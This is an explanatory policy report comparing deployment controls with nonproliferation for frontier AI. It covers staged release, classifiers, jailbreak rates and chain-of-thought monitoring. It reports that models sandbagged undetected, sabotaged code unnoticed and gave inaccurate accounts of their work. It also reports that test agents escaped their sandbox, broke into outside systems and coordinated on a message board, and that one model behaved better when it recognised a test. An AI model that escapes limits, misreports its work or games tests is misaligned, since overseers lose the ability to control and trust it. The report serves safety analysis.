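# Deployment Controls or Nonproliferation: Two Strategies for Making Advanced AI Safe

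## What are the two strategies, and what does each try to prevent?

Deployment controls and nonproliferation are two strategies for preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Advocates of deployment controls would let many companies, governments and individuals build and use powerful systems. They would manage the risk by setting terms of release, monitoring how people use the systems, and making society more resilient to harm. Advocates of nonproliferation would keep the most capable systems in few hands by controlling the chips developers need, licensing developers, guarding finished systems against theft and limiting free downloads. Almost every actual policy combines the two strategies, but they sometimes conflict, because a measure that keeps a dangerous capability from criminals may also keep it from the people who defend against them. How much to emphasize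 each became an urgent question in 2026, when new AI systems' skill at finding software flaws led the US government to treat access to particular models as a national security matter.

### The path of a model

The debate is mostly about frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability of their time. Training one takes a great deal of computing power, which specialised chips supply. The policy researcher Helen Toner notes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the clusters used may contain hundreds of thousands of leading-edge chips. Equipment on that scale is hard to hide and comes from few suppliers, so chips are a natural thing to control. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), nonproliferation in AI typically means restricting chips, for instance through export controls, though the paper extends the idea to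 finished models and to the algorithms and data behind them. Anderljung and Hazell's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* adds that cloud companies that rent out computing power could check who their customers are. Deployment controls apply only later, once there is a trained model to deploy.

A government can also regulate training itself, by requiring a licence or forbidding certain training runs. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) therefore lists securing weights and algorithmic secrets among the ways to limit proliferation. It also lists a more speculative measure, building models that run only on particular hardware, so that a thief could not easily use a stolen copy.

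Developers usually use a new model inside the company before anyone outside sees it, and neither strategy covers this internal deployment well. A limit on the number of developers doesn't restrict how the permitted ones use their models internally, and conditions on release don't apply yet. Amos Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards have to cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

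The next step may be a limited release. According to ORF Middle East, a policy institute, the US company Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, through a limited-release programme in April 2026. *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, explains the reasoning behind such releases. The White House hoped that American companies and agencies would fix as many software vulnerabilities as possible before adversaries had similar tools, and the leading developers provided, and sometimes paid for, limited access to models with advanced cybersecurity skills.

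General access can take two forms. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and customers send in requests. The developer can train the model to refuse some requests, run classifiers that block others, monitor accounts and cut users off. Users look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model to do what those safeguards should prevent. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that the developer cannot recall such a model, and that users can get around its built-in safeguards by jailbreaking it or by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on their own data. Most deployment controls stop working once the weights are released, which is why advocates of nonproliferation care so much about open release.

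The last stage is the effects in the world. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, uses phishing as an example. An attacker scans social media profiles, picks targets, has a model draft a personal message and then uses the passwords that victims send back. The model cannot distinguish a fraudster's request for a persuasive email from a marketer's. Most of the protection therefore comes from mail filters, browser warnings, security features in operating systems and staff training, which work the same way whether a person or any model wrote the email.

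The further upstream a measure acts on this path, the more legitimate use it tends to block along with misuse. Anderljung and Hazell call this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". For example, a rule that stops a model from producing any text about violence also stops it from helping with a war novel. They still favour upstream limits where the possible harm is severe, where later measures are not enough by themselves, or where developers can target the limit narrowly.

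### What the terms mean

A useful definition of nonproliferation comes from two of its opponents. For Narayanan and Kapoor, nonproliferation policies "limit the number of actors who can obtain powerful AI capabilities". They give three examples:

- export controls on hardware or software, meant to limit the ability of countries to build, acquire or operate powerful AI;
- licences to build or distribute it;
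- bans on open-weight models, because nobody can control where a downloaded copy goes next.

These measures differ greatly in how demanding they are. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, call chip export controls a modest intervention that countries routinely make. They consider licensing and limits on open weights much more demanding, because these would give a government continuing authority over which models companies may release. Another version restricts access according to who would get the capability. Tobias Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for the research organisation RAND, considers regimes that aim to keep dangerous capabilities from untrustworthy actors. Such a regime could in principle give access to many trusted ones.

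Deployment controls are the conditions that a developer or deployer sets on a model's release and use. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model, such as a hospital or a bank, and may not be the developer. The controls include staged deployment, the safeguards already described, monitoring, and fail-safes, which limit the damage when a system malfunctions. Staged deployment means releasing the model to successively wider groups, with each step depending on the results of testing and of the previous step.

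Resilience usually accompanies deployment controls but is distinct from them. Kapoor and Narayanan define it as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Much of the work is done by people outside AI companies, such as those who screen orders for synthetic DNA or patch old software. A nonproliferation policy that depends on secrecy fails if someone steals a model's weights, whereas resilience includes preparing for such thefts.

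The two strategies have separate origins. Deployment controls go back to GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI first released only a small version, citing the danger that people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in May and August and the largest in November, watching for signs of misuse between releases. Nonproliferation took its vocabulary from nuclear policy, mainly from the 1968 treaty that limits which states may have nuclear weapons. The analogy is loose. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes in its *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) that nuclear weapons started within government, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology with many private companies involved.

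### Four dangers

People who argue about these strategies often have different disasters in mind. Four need separating.

Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with AI, from fraud to a biological attack. An accident is unintended harm from a system that works badly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a sepsis-prediction tool made by the health-software company Epic. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, information that comes too late to help predict sepsis. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its operators did not intend and they cannot stop it. The remaining danger is abuse of power, in which a company or government uses an AI capability that others lack to dominate them.

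The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment written with guidance from more than 100 experts, sorts risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts both unreliable systems and loss of control under malfunctions, and has no separate chapter on abuse of power. The finer division works better for comparing the two strategies, because a measure that helps against a faulty sepsis tool may do nothing about a model that resists shutdown.

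Advocates of nonproliferation usually present it as a way to prevent misuse. Toner sets out their argument before criticising it: AI will make attacks on infrastructure or with new pathogens much easier, enough people want to carry out such attacks, society cannot reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or millions. Advocates conclude that the models should be kept away from those people. When pressed, Toner finds, they are often at least as worried about AI systems taking over, which is a different reason for the same policy. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if future AI is a superintelligence, limiting it to a handful of actors looks appealing and possibly necessary, since governments could then monitor them. But the two aims require different rules. A government might need to watch only the few developers with the largest clusters to guard against takeover, whereas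 guarding against terrorism means keeping a given capability from everyone who might abuse it, even after it has become cheap.

Deployment controls work best against accidents. A developer that widens access step by step can find faults while few people depend on the system, and a fail-safe limits the damage from any faults that remain. These controls also help somewhat against misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that training a model to refuse harmful requests makes misuse harder for casual wrongdoers, but they call such training extremely brittle against determined ones and would rely mainly on downstream defences, such as secure infrastructure and good cybersecurity. They think these defences protect against a misaligned AI system, one that acts against its developer's or user's intent, as well as against a human attacker.

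Toner shares their preference for resilience against misuse but does not take this further step. She argues that societies have long experience with bad actors using new tools but none with machines more capable than people, so she is much less confident that adaptation would help there. Much of the wider disagreement depends on how likely people think loss of control is. Those who consider it a remote possibility have little reason to accept the drawbacks of keeping AI in few hands, but resilience may seem beside the point to anyone who thinks it likely.

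Neither strategy was originally meant to prevent abuse of power. Nonproliferation assumes that the few who keep the technology will not misuse it, and a developer's own deployment controls do not bind the developer. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls, gated releases and heavy-handed guardrails could consolidate power in a few companies and US agencies. Gated releases and guardrails are deployment controls, so the concern applies to both strategies. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence institute, makes the related argument that treating access as a security question leaves most people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington with little say in the result.

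### Where one strategy ends and the other begins

Writers draw the line between deployment controls and nonproliferation in different places. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rest nonproliferation on three pillars: control of chips, security for weights, and technical safeguards that make a model less likely to help an attacker. So they count a public chatbot's refusal to help an attacker as nonproliferation. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* includes "structured access" (controlled access for a limited set of users) under limiting proliferation, although many developers would call this careful deployment. Anderljung and Hazell group content safeguards, limits on open release and chip controls together as "capabilities interventions", separate from measures that reduce or respond to harm after misuse has begun.

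Narayanan and Kapoor also define nonproliferation broadly, but they base their definition on who controls an AI system. They rank the possible holders of control from most to least central: governments, model developers, application developers (who build products on top of a model), deployers and end users. What they call the nonproliferation mindset places control as high on this list as possible, while the resilience mindset usually places it as low as possible. Their examples of the nonproliferation mindset include deleting dual-use knowledge from a model and preventing downstream developers from fine-tuning it. A model with a hundred million users could therefore still be a case of nonproliferation if its developer alone decides what they may do with it.

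Toner opposes nonproliferation but supports one practice that could be considered a form of it. She approves of the current practice of keeping new frontier models private while open equivalents follow months or years later, because the delay gives society an "adaptation buffer", or time to prepare.

If a developer gives only a hundred vetted firms access to a new model, the developer will call this the first step of a staged deployment. A critic will call it nonproliferation, since the rest of the world is shut out. Both descriptions are accurate, so arguing over the label doesn't help. It is more useful to ask who may build the model or hold its weights and, separately, on what terms people may use it.

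| | Few conditions on use | Strict conditions on use |
|---|---|---|
| **Many may build or hold** | DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model from January 2025: anyone may download, run and alter the weights | AI medical devices in the United States: many companies may build them, under supervision by the Food and Drug Administration |
| **Few may build or hold** | US export controls on AI chips: fewer countries can train frontier models, but the controls put no conditions on how American developers use theirs | Anthropic's Mythos 5: vetted partners have access, on strict terms, and do not receive the weights |

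The hundred firms belong in the bottom right cell with Mythos 5 because they can use the model only under certain conditions and don't have its weights. Restrictions can vary within a cell. According to Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*, an opinion column on the US restrictions of June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 returned with more guardrails built in, while partners with access to Mythos 5 accepted far stricter terms in exchange for having fewer of its capabilities switched off. Anthropic kept the weights of both models, but limited Fable 5 mainly through software and Mythos 5 mainly through contracts.

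Models can also move between cells. At the start of 2019, the full version of GPT-2 was in the bottom row, with only OpenAI holding the weights. By November it was in the top left. An open-weight model cannot move back to the bottom row, so a developer unsure which row a model belongs in has a reason to start there.

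## How do staged deployment, monitoring and fail-safes work, and how well do they hold?

A developer that starts with tight restrictions has to decide when to loosen them, and for whom. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a good case study because the company published a long account of its tests, its access tiers and some of the gaps in its monitoring. Most of the numbers come from OpenAI, which had a product to sell, so the few outside tests deserve extra attention.

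### Testing for danger

Staged deployment starts with capability tests. The developer fixes thresholds in advance, tests the model against them and applies the safeguards that belong to the highest threshold the model reaches. OpenAI keeps its thresholds in a policy called the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, gives two conditions, either of which puts a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity:

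- the model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help;
- the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when someone gives it only a broad goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach it.

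Benchmarks alone could not have settled the question. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but the flaws were public, so its training data may have included them. On one task, it failed to exploit the given flaw, then used a different one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore tested Astra on 20 flaws that became public after its training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

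OpenAI's security experts also had Astra attack a real browser and a real operating system, supervising for safety but giving no hints. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and it took 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the public release. It broke the operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security lab, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but broke no fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The two findings are difficult to reconcile because OpenAI withheld the names and configurations of its targets, and the Critical label rested as much on judgement as on measurement.

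The same is true in biology, where Astra stayed below the Critical level. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts on where to set the pass mark for three new tests, and admitted that the choice was difficult.

Thresholds also depend on tests that reveal what the model can do. OpenAI's researchers pushed Astra to underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging, and failed to detect it. This is evidence that Astra can sandbag undetected, not that it is inclined to, but the ability alone makes capability tests less reliable.

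### Who got which version

OpenAI released Astra in stages, from few users to many. On 3 September it gave the model to customers of Daybreak, its programme for people who defend software, with paying ChatGPT users to follow, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Those first customers got the model with all its cyber safeguards on. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced security features. OpenAI planned to widen access for verified defenders afterwards through a tier called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic had also started with selected partners when it released Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing in April.

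Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* says the public version is limited to defensive tasks such as reviewing code and is blocked from creating exploits. In OpenAI's tests, standard Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that an attacker could really use a given flaw, and the Daybreak Blue tier completed 92%. For red-teaming, or attacking a system with its owner's permission to test it, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests.

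OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* pairs a more permissive tier, Daybreak Red, with a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. That model had reached only the High threshold, one level below Critical (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026), so the loosest terms applied to the less capable model.

The safeguards hinder defenders outside the programme. A volunteer who maintains widely used software and wants to know whether a reported flaw is serious gets the same refusals as a criminal. OpenAI expected this and warned that the safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately wanted.

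Admission to the looser tiers depends on identity. Organisations apply for their teams, while individuals can verify their identity and request access. Individuals who do not turn on stronger account security get only the standard version, because a thief who takes over a verified account also gets its privileges. OpenAI counts compromised accounts among the threats it plans for, and it is also restricting access for what it calls high-risk entities and jurisdictions. A verified person could still misuse their access, so the programmes keep monitoring their members and still block the most dangerous kinds of help.

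### Layers, and when they fail together

The general version of Astra has several safeguards against requests for help with an attack. OpenAI trained the model to refuse disallowed requests, including through practice against automated attackers. For higher-risk uses, small classifiers also monitor the network's internal activity while the model writes. If the activity resembles a pattern associated with harmful content, the output pauses until a separate check clears it. A fast classifier scans every conversation for sensitive topics in biology and cybersecurity and passes what it flags to a slower model, which identifies the kind of threat the answer might pose and blocks the most dangerous answers. If an account repeatedly triggers these systems, OpenAI may have a person review it, limit it to a stricter version of Astra that refuses most work useful for both attack and defence, or ban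 it.

The benefit of stacking safeguards like this depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the chance that an attack gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. If one weakness makes all three miss the same attacks, 10% still get through.

Reality is probably somewhere in between, and even a small shared weakness lets many more attacks through. If 1% of attacks exploit a flaw common to all three layers, and each layer still misses 10% overall, then each misses about 9.1% of the remaining attacks. The total that gets through is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³, or about 1.07%. That is more than ten times the 0.1% expected if the layers failed independently. Nearly all of it comes from the shared flaw, so adding a fourth layer with the same flaw would hardly help.

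OpenAI trained Astra's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers to make their failures less correlated. How well this works against a determined attacker has to be tested. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built classifiers around a model and found that the system stopped every existing attack they tried on requests for help with causing catastrophic harm. They then designed an attack on the whole pipeline, which succeeded on 71% of those requests. Their pipeline was a research prototype, so the number does not carry over to Astra, but the result shows that stopping every existing attack tried is weak evidence that a system will stop new ones.

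### How much effort a jailbreak takes

OpenAI tested Astra's trained refusals alone, with the other layers off, on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. These are the shares that each model refused:

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
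| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The table exaggerates the improvement because attacker models wrote these prompts to beat earlier OpenAI models. Astra's own scores are more informative, since half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. In cybersecurity, 8.5% of attempts got past the refusals, leaving the other layers to stop them. An attacker who could try ten such prompts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

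SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested a version of Astra with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. On OpenAI's own test of severe biological requests, Astra had scored 99.8% for safety. The two sets of requests differ, and SecureBio has pointed out that answers other than refusals vary considerably in risk. Even so, a developer's in-house score seems to be a poor predictor of what outside testers will find.

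For serious misuse, the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak matters more than the success rate of a single prompt, because an attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak many times. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the best-known trial, run by Anthropic. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early prototype without finding a jailbreak that got detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while refusing only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic and using 23.7% more computation. When Anthropic opened a public demonstration of the later version in February 2025, four participants got through all eight levels within about a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

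The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined, but they were becoming harder to find (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025). For biological misuse, the time an expert needed to find one rose from about 10 minutes on one model to more than 7 hours on another released six months later.

Astra's testers worked on a larger scale. One part of OpenAI's automated search used about 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips, or roughly 23 years on a single chip. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help build exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. Four private companies, which could see at which stage a safeguard had blocked them, found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI still thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this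 kind, and aims to make them hard to find.

A safeguard that takes a few weeks of expert work to break is a real defence against an impulsive or unskilled attacker, but much less of one against a government or a well-funded criminal group, which can easily pay for that work.

### What the model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that a model cannot judge harm because it lacks context. In their phishing example, an email is fraudulent because of the list of targets, the fake login page and the use of the stolen passwords, all of which lie outside the conversation. The developer can let the model write persuasive emails and help fraudsters, or forbid them and lose marketers as customers. Better classifiers and more training don't solve this, because the information that would separate the two cases isn't in the input.

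The argument is most convincing when the harmful output looks ordinary. A request for a working attack on a fully updated browser reveals much more about the person asking, because few people need one. But some defenders do need one to prove to a software maker that a flaw is real, and the same exploit would work equally well for a criminal.

One reply is that a developer can see more than a single request. Anderljung and Hazell suggest flagging users who consistently produce inappropriate content and adjusting their access, which would not affect most users if the classifier is reliable enough. Repeated attempts help an attacker get past refusals, but they also make the attacker more likely to be flagged. If a monitor flags only 5% of harmful requests, the chance of at least one flag for a user who makes 50 of them is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

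That figure assumes that each request has an independent 5% chance of being flagged and that all 50 come from one account. Even then, the first flag comes on average at the twentieth request, by which time the user may have had nineteen answers. A user who spreads the requests over ten accounts has only a 23% chance of a flag on each account, and a flag then exposes only a tenth of the activity. False alarms also accumulate. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand, someone who makes a thousand harmless requests has a 63% chance of at least one flag. A person or an automated system has to review all the flagged cases.

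OpenAI's threat model includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. For high-risk users, its monitoring covers more than a single conversation. Companies that build products on Astra can attach an identifier for each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole product. OpenAI still calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool".

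Monitoring across requests also requires records, which OpenAI has promised some customers it will not keep. Under these "Zero Data Retention" commitments, OpenAI cannot always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation. Similarly, when a program sends each request separately, with no lasting label for the conversation, OpenAI's monitor for misbehaving agents can check the requests one at a time but cannot connect them into a sequence. The customers with the best reasons for privacy, such as hospitals and law firms, are therefore asking for an arrangement that makes the context argument hardest to answer.

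So monitoring recovers some of the missing context, much more about the person asking than about the target. OpenAI can see that a verified security tester wants to attack a certain server, but it usually can't see whether the server's owner has agreed.

### Stopping a system that is already running

Checks on users don't help when the user is honest and the system misbehaves. That danger grows with agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent might delete files or access an account it isn't authorized to use.

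OpenAI gave Astra a separate monitor that reads the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out as it works) and its actions. The monitor can pause or end a conversation when it detects something severe. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review what happened and resume. When another company's software is calling the model, the task stops.

Stock exchanges have a similar safeguard, the circuit breaker, which halts trading after prices have begun to fall. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the circuit breakers that followed the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in prices in which automated trading may have played a part. Like a circuit breaker, Astra's monitor can intervene after harm has occurred, because it runs alongside the agent rather than approving each step. The monitor also doesn't cover one of the older interfaces through which software can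 call Astra, because the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there.

The monitor's usefulness depends on whether the chain of thought shows the model's real reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers asked both models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. When the reasoning ran to about a thousand tokens (fragments of words), Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. A model with that much control over its reasoning could presumably leave out incriminating parts. When researchers told Astra to sabotage code without getting caught, it sometimes succeeded. Monitors that also saw its actions did better, and in one test they caught every case of cheating, probably because the actions were blatant. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide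 complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the problem may be limited to simpler misdeeds.

Monitoring also depends on how quickly people act on an alarm. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, although it should have had no internet access. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later. That delay was harmless for a chatbot query, but it is a sizeable share of the time available to stop an agent that can break a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

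OpenAI can also decline to release a model, as it did soon afterwards with GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the company had dropped a launch planned for October because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. This may be partly because the model had become better at persisting with difficult tasks, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains. An agent that pushes through obstacles may also push through limits that its user set on purpose. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and respecting such limits.

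This is good evidence that a release gate can stop a product that is nearly ready. The news came out just before OpenAI's annual developer conference, an awkward time to withdraw a flagship. But OpenAI chose the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself, and a company under more commercial pressure might respond differently to the same results.

### Open weights

The trained refusals are the only one of Astra's safeguards contained in the model's weights. The classifiers, monitors, account reviews and identity checks run on OpenAI's servers or depend on its staff, so a downloaded copy of the model would come without them. It would still have the refusals, but its new owner could remove those by fine-tuning. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) argues that officials vetting a hosted model can count its safeguards in its favour, but with an open model they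 have to assume the safeguards will fail, which may set the bar for release prohibitively high.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive tampering. One approach trains a finished model to suppress dangerous knowledge, but traces usually remain in the weights, and fine-tuning can bring the knowledge back. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead filtered text on dangerous biology out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. They then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times better than models with earlier defences, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities.

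The filtering result is promising but has clear limits. The models were small by frontier standards, and they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Someone with more data and computing power could also keep training them for longer. Filtering makes sense for biology, where a developer can leave out a fairly specific set of texts, but it looks much less promising for cybersecurity. Leicht and Phillips-Robins observe that advanced hacking skills emerge when developers train models to be software engineers, and a model trained without programming text would be hard to sell to programmers.

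### What happens before release

Even perfect release controls would not cover what a developer does with a model before release. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, when the agents escaped the test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios reported that two OpenAI employees later said at a security conference that the agents had created a message board and left information there about the flaws they found. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the records and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked.

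Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

The harm in these cases came from the capability tests that begin staged deployment, not from misuse, and no customer was involved. To learn whether a model can hack, a developer has to let it try, often with the usual safeguards off. OpenAI believes, based on later testing, that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which would mean that its customers were using models under tighter controls than its own researchers were.

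OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August. For Astra and similar models, it encrypted the stored copies, extended monitoring to all internal tool use, and began requiring an alignment test before staff could use a model. It also built a test from the incident that gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of runs, and Astra in none.

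Mint reported that in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, by contrast, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people then install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported that, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, a pre-release version of Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. The results may differ because Astra learned to avoid the kind of cheating that OpenAI looked for without becoming more restrained in general. Astra may also behave better when it recognises a test. In a replay of internal coding tasks, its reasoning showed such awareness in 8.83% of cases, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability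 in other settings.

Well before these incidents, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that internal deployment needs its own oversight. They noted that the most advanced systems exist inside companies first, where their most valuable use may be to automate the company's own AI research. A company that pulls ahead this way has less reason to share the system with customers or rivals. Some systems might then be used only inside the company, where conditions on release never apply.

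Stix and colleagues particularly worry that a system secretly pursuing its own aims might gain influence over the research that produces its successors, or that a company might accumulate so much power unnoticed that it could disrupt democratic institutions. They recommend tests for such scheming before internal use, rules on which staff may use a system and for what, dedicated oversight bodies inside the company, disclosure to selected government agencies, and joint emergency plans.

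The obvious weakness of the April 2025 argument was a lack of evidence. As its authors acknowledged, almost nothing was publicly known about how companies used their models internally, including whether they applied much scrutiny. Outside review of every internal use would also slow down safety research along with everything else. Another objection is that developers have strong reasons of their own to keep agents under control, but the July incidents weaken it, since both companies had such reasons to contain their tests and failed. OpenAI's new rules for Astra partly follow the recommendation on testing before internal use. However, they are still the company's own rules, and they did not prevent the escape of 20 September, after which OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

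Closing the gap may not require new laws. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union and found that, in most of them, the word "deploy" could be read to include internal use. But a licensing scheme that only examined models before release would miss internal use. Leicht and Phillips-Robins criticize the licensing proposals that circulated in Washington in 2026 for this reason, noting that some of the most serious future risks might come from inside the companies.

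## How would frontier development be restricted to a few actors?

Rules on internal use apply only to developers who already have a frontier model. Nonproliferation starts earlier, by restricting who can develop one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for this. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The plan targets "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. It borrows from policy on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, where governments control scarce materials, guard know-how and require safeguards at civilian facilities. The AI counterparts are compute security, information security and AI security, respectively.

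### The three pillars

Compute security means knowing where every high-end AI chip is. A seller would apply to the government for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Companies with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale and relocation. AI companies and other data centre owners would have to admit inspectors, who would compare the chips on site with the declared inventory. Tamper-evident cameras would monitor the sites between visits, and officials would confirm that chips written off as obsolete were out of use.

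Chipmakers would add features to the firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip. One feature would show roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to signals from several known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be at most 300 kilometres away. A smuggler could hide a chip by keeping it offline, but another feature would make chips stop working unless they regularly received a signed permission. Chips could also be blocked from connecting to others outside an approved list, which would make it harder to assemble a large cluster from smuggled parts. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce smuggling but not end it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites a December 2025 Reuters report that Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, had built location software. It also cites a House committee's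 approval in March 2026 of the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks.

Information security protects model weights and research secrets, and laboratories would do most of the work. They would give access to the weights only to staff who need it, watch for employees who might leak them, and take simpler precautions such as closing the blinds during internal presentations. Governments would share intelligence about hackers and change the law to permit stricter background checks. People could evade these protections by hacking, by bribing staff, by leaking secrets because they believe AI should be free, or by pressuring a researcher who visits family in a rival country.

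The plan doesn't try to keep out a superpower's intelligence services. Hendrycks and colleagues think that would take years and drive away talent, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They worry more that the weights will be published than that a rival state will steal them, because publication would also give access to terrorists, who are far more likely than a rival state to make a bioweapon.

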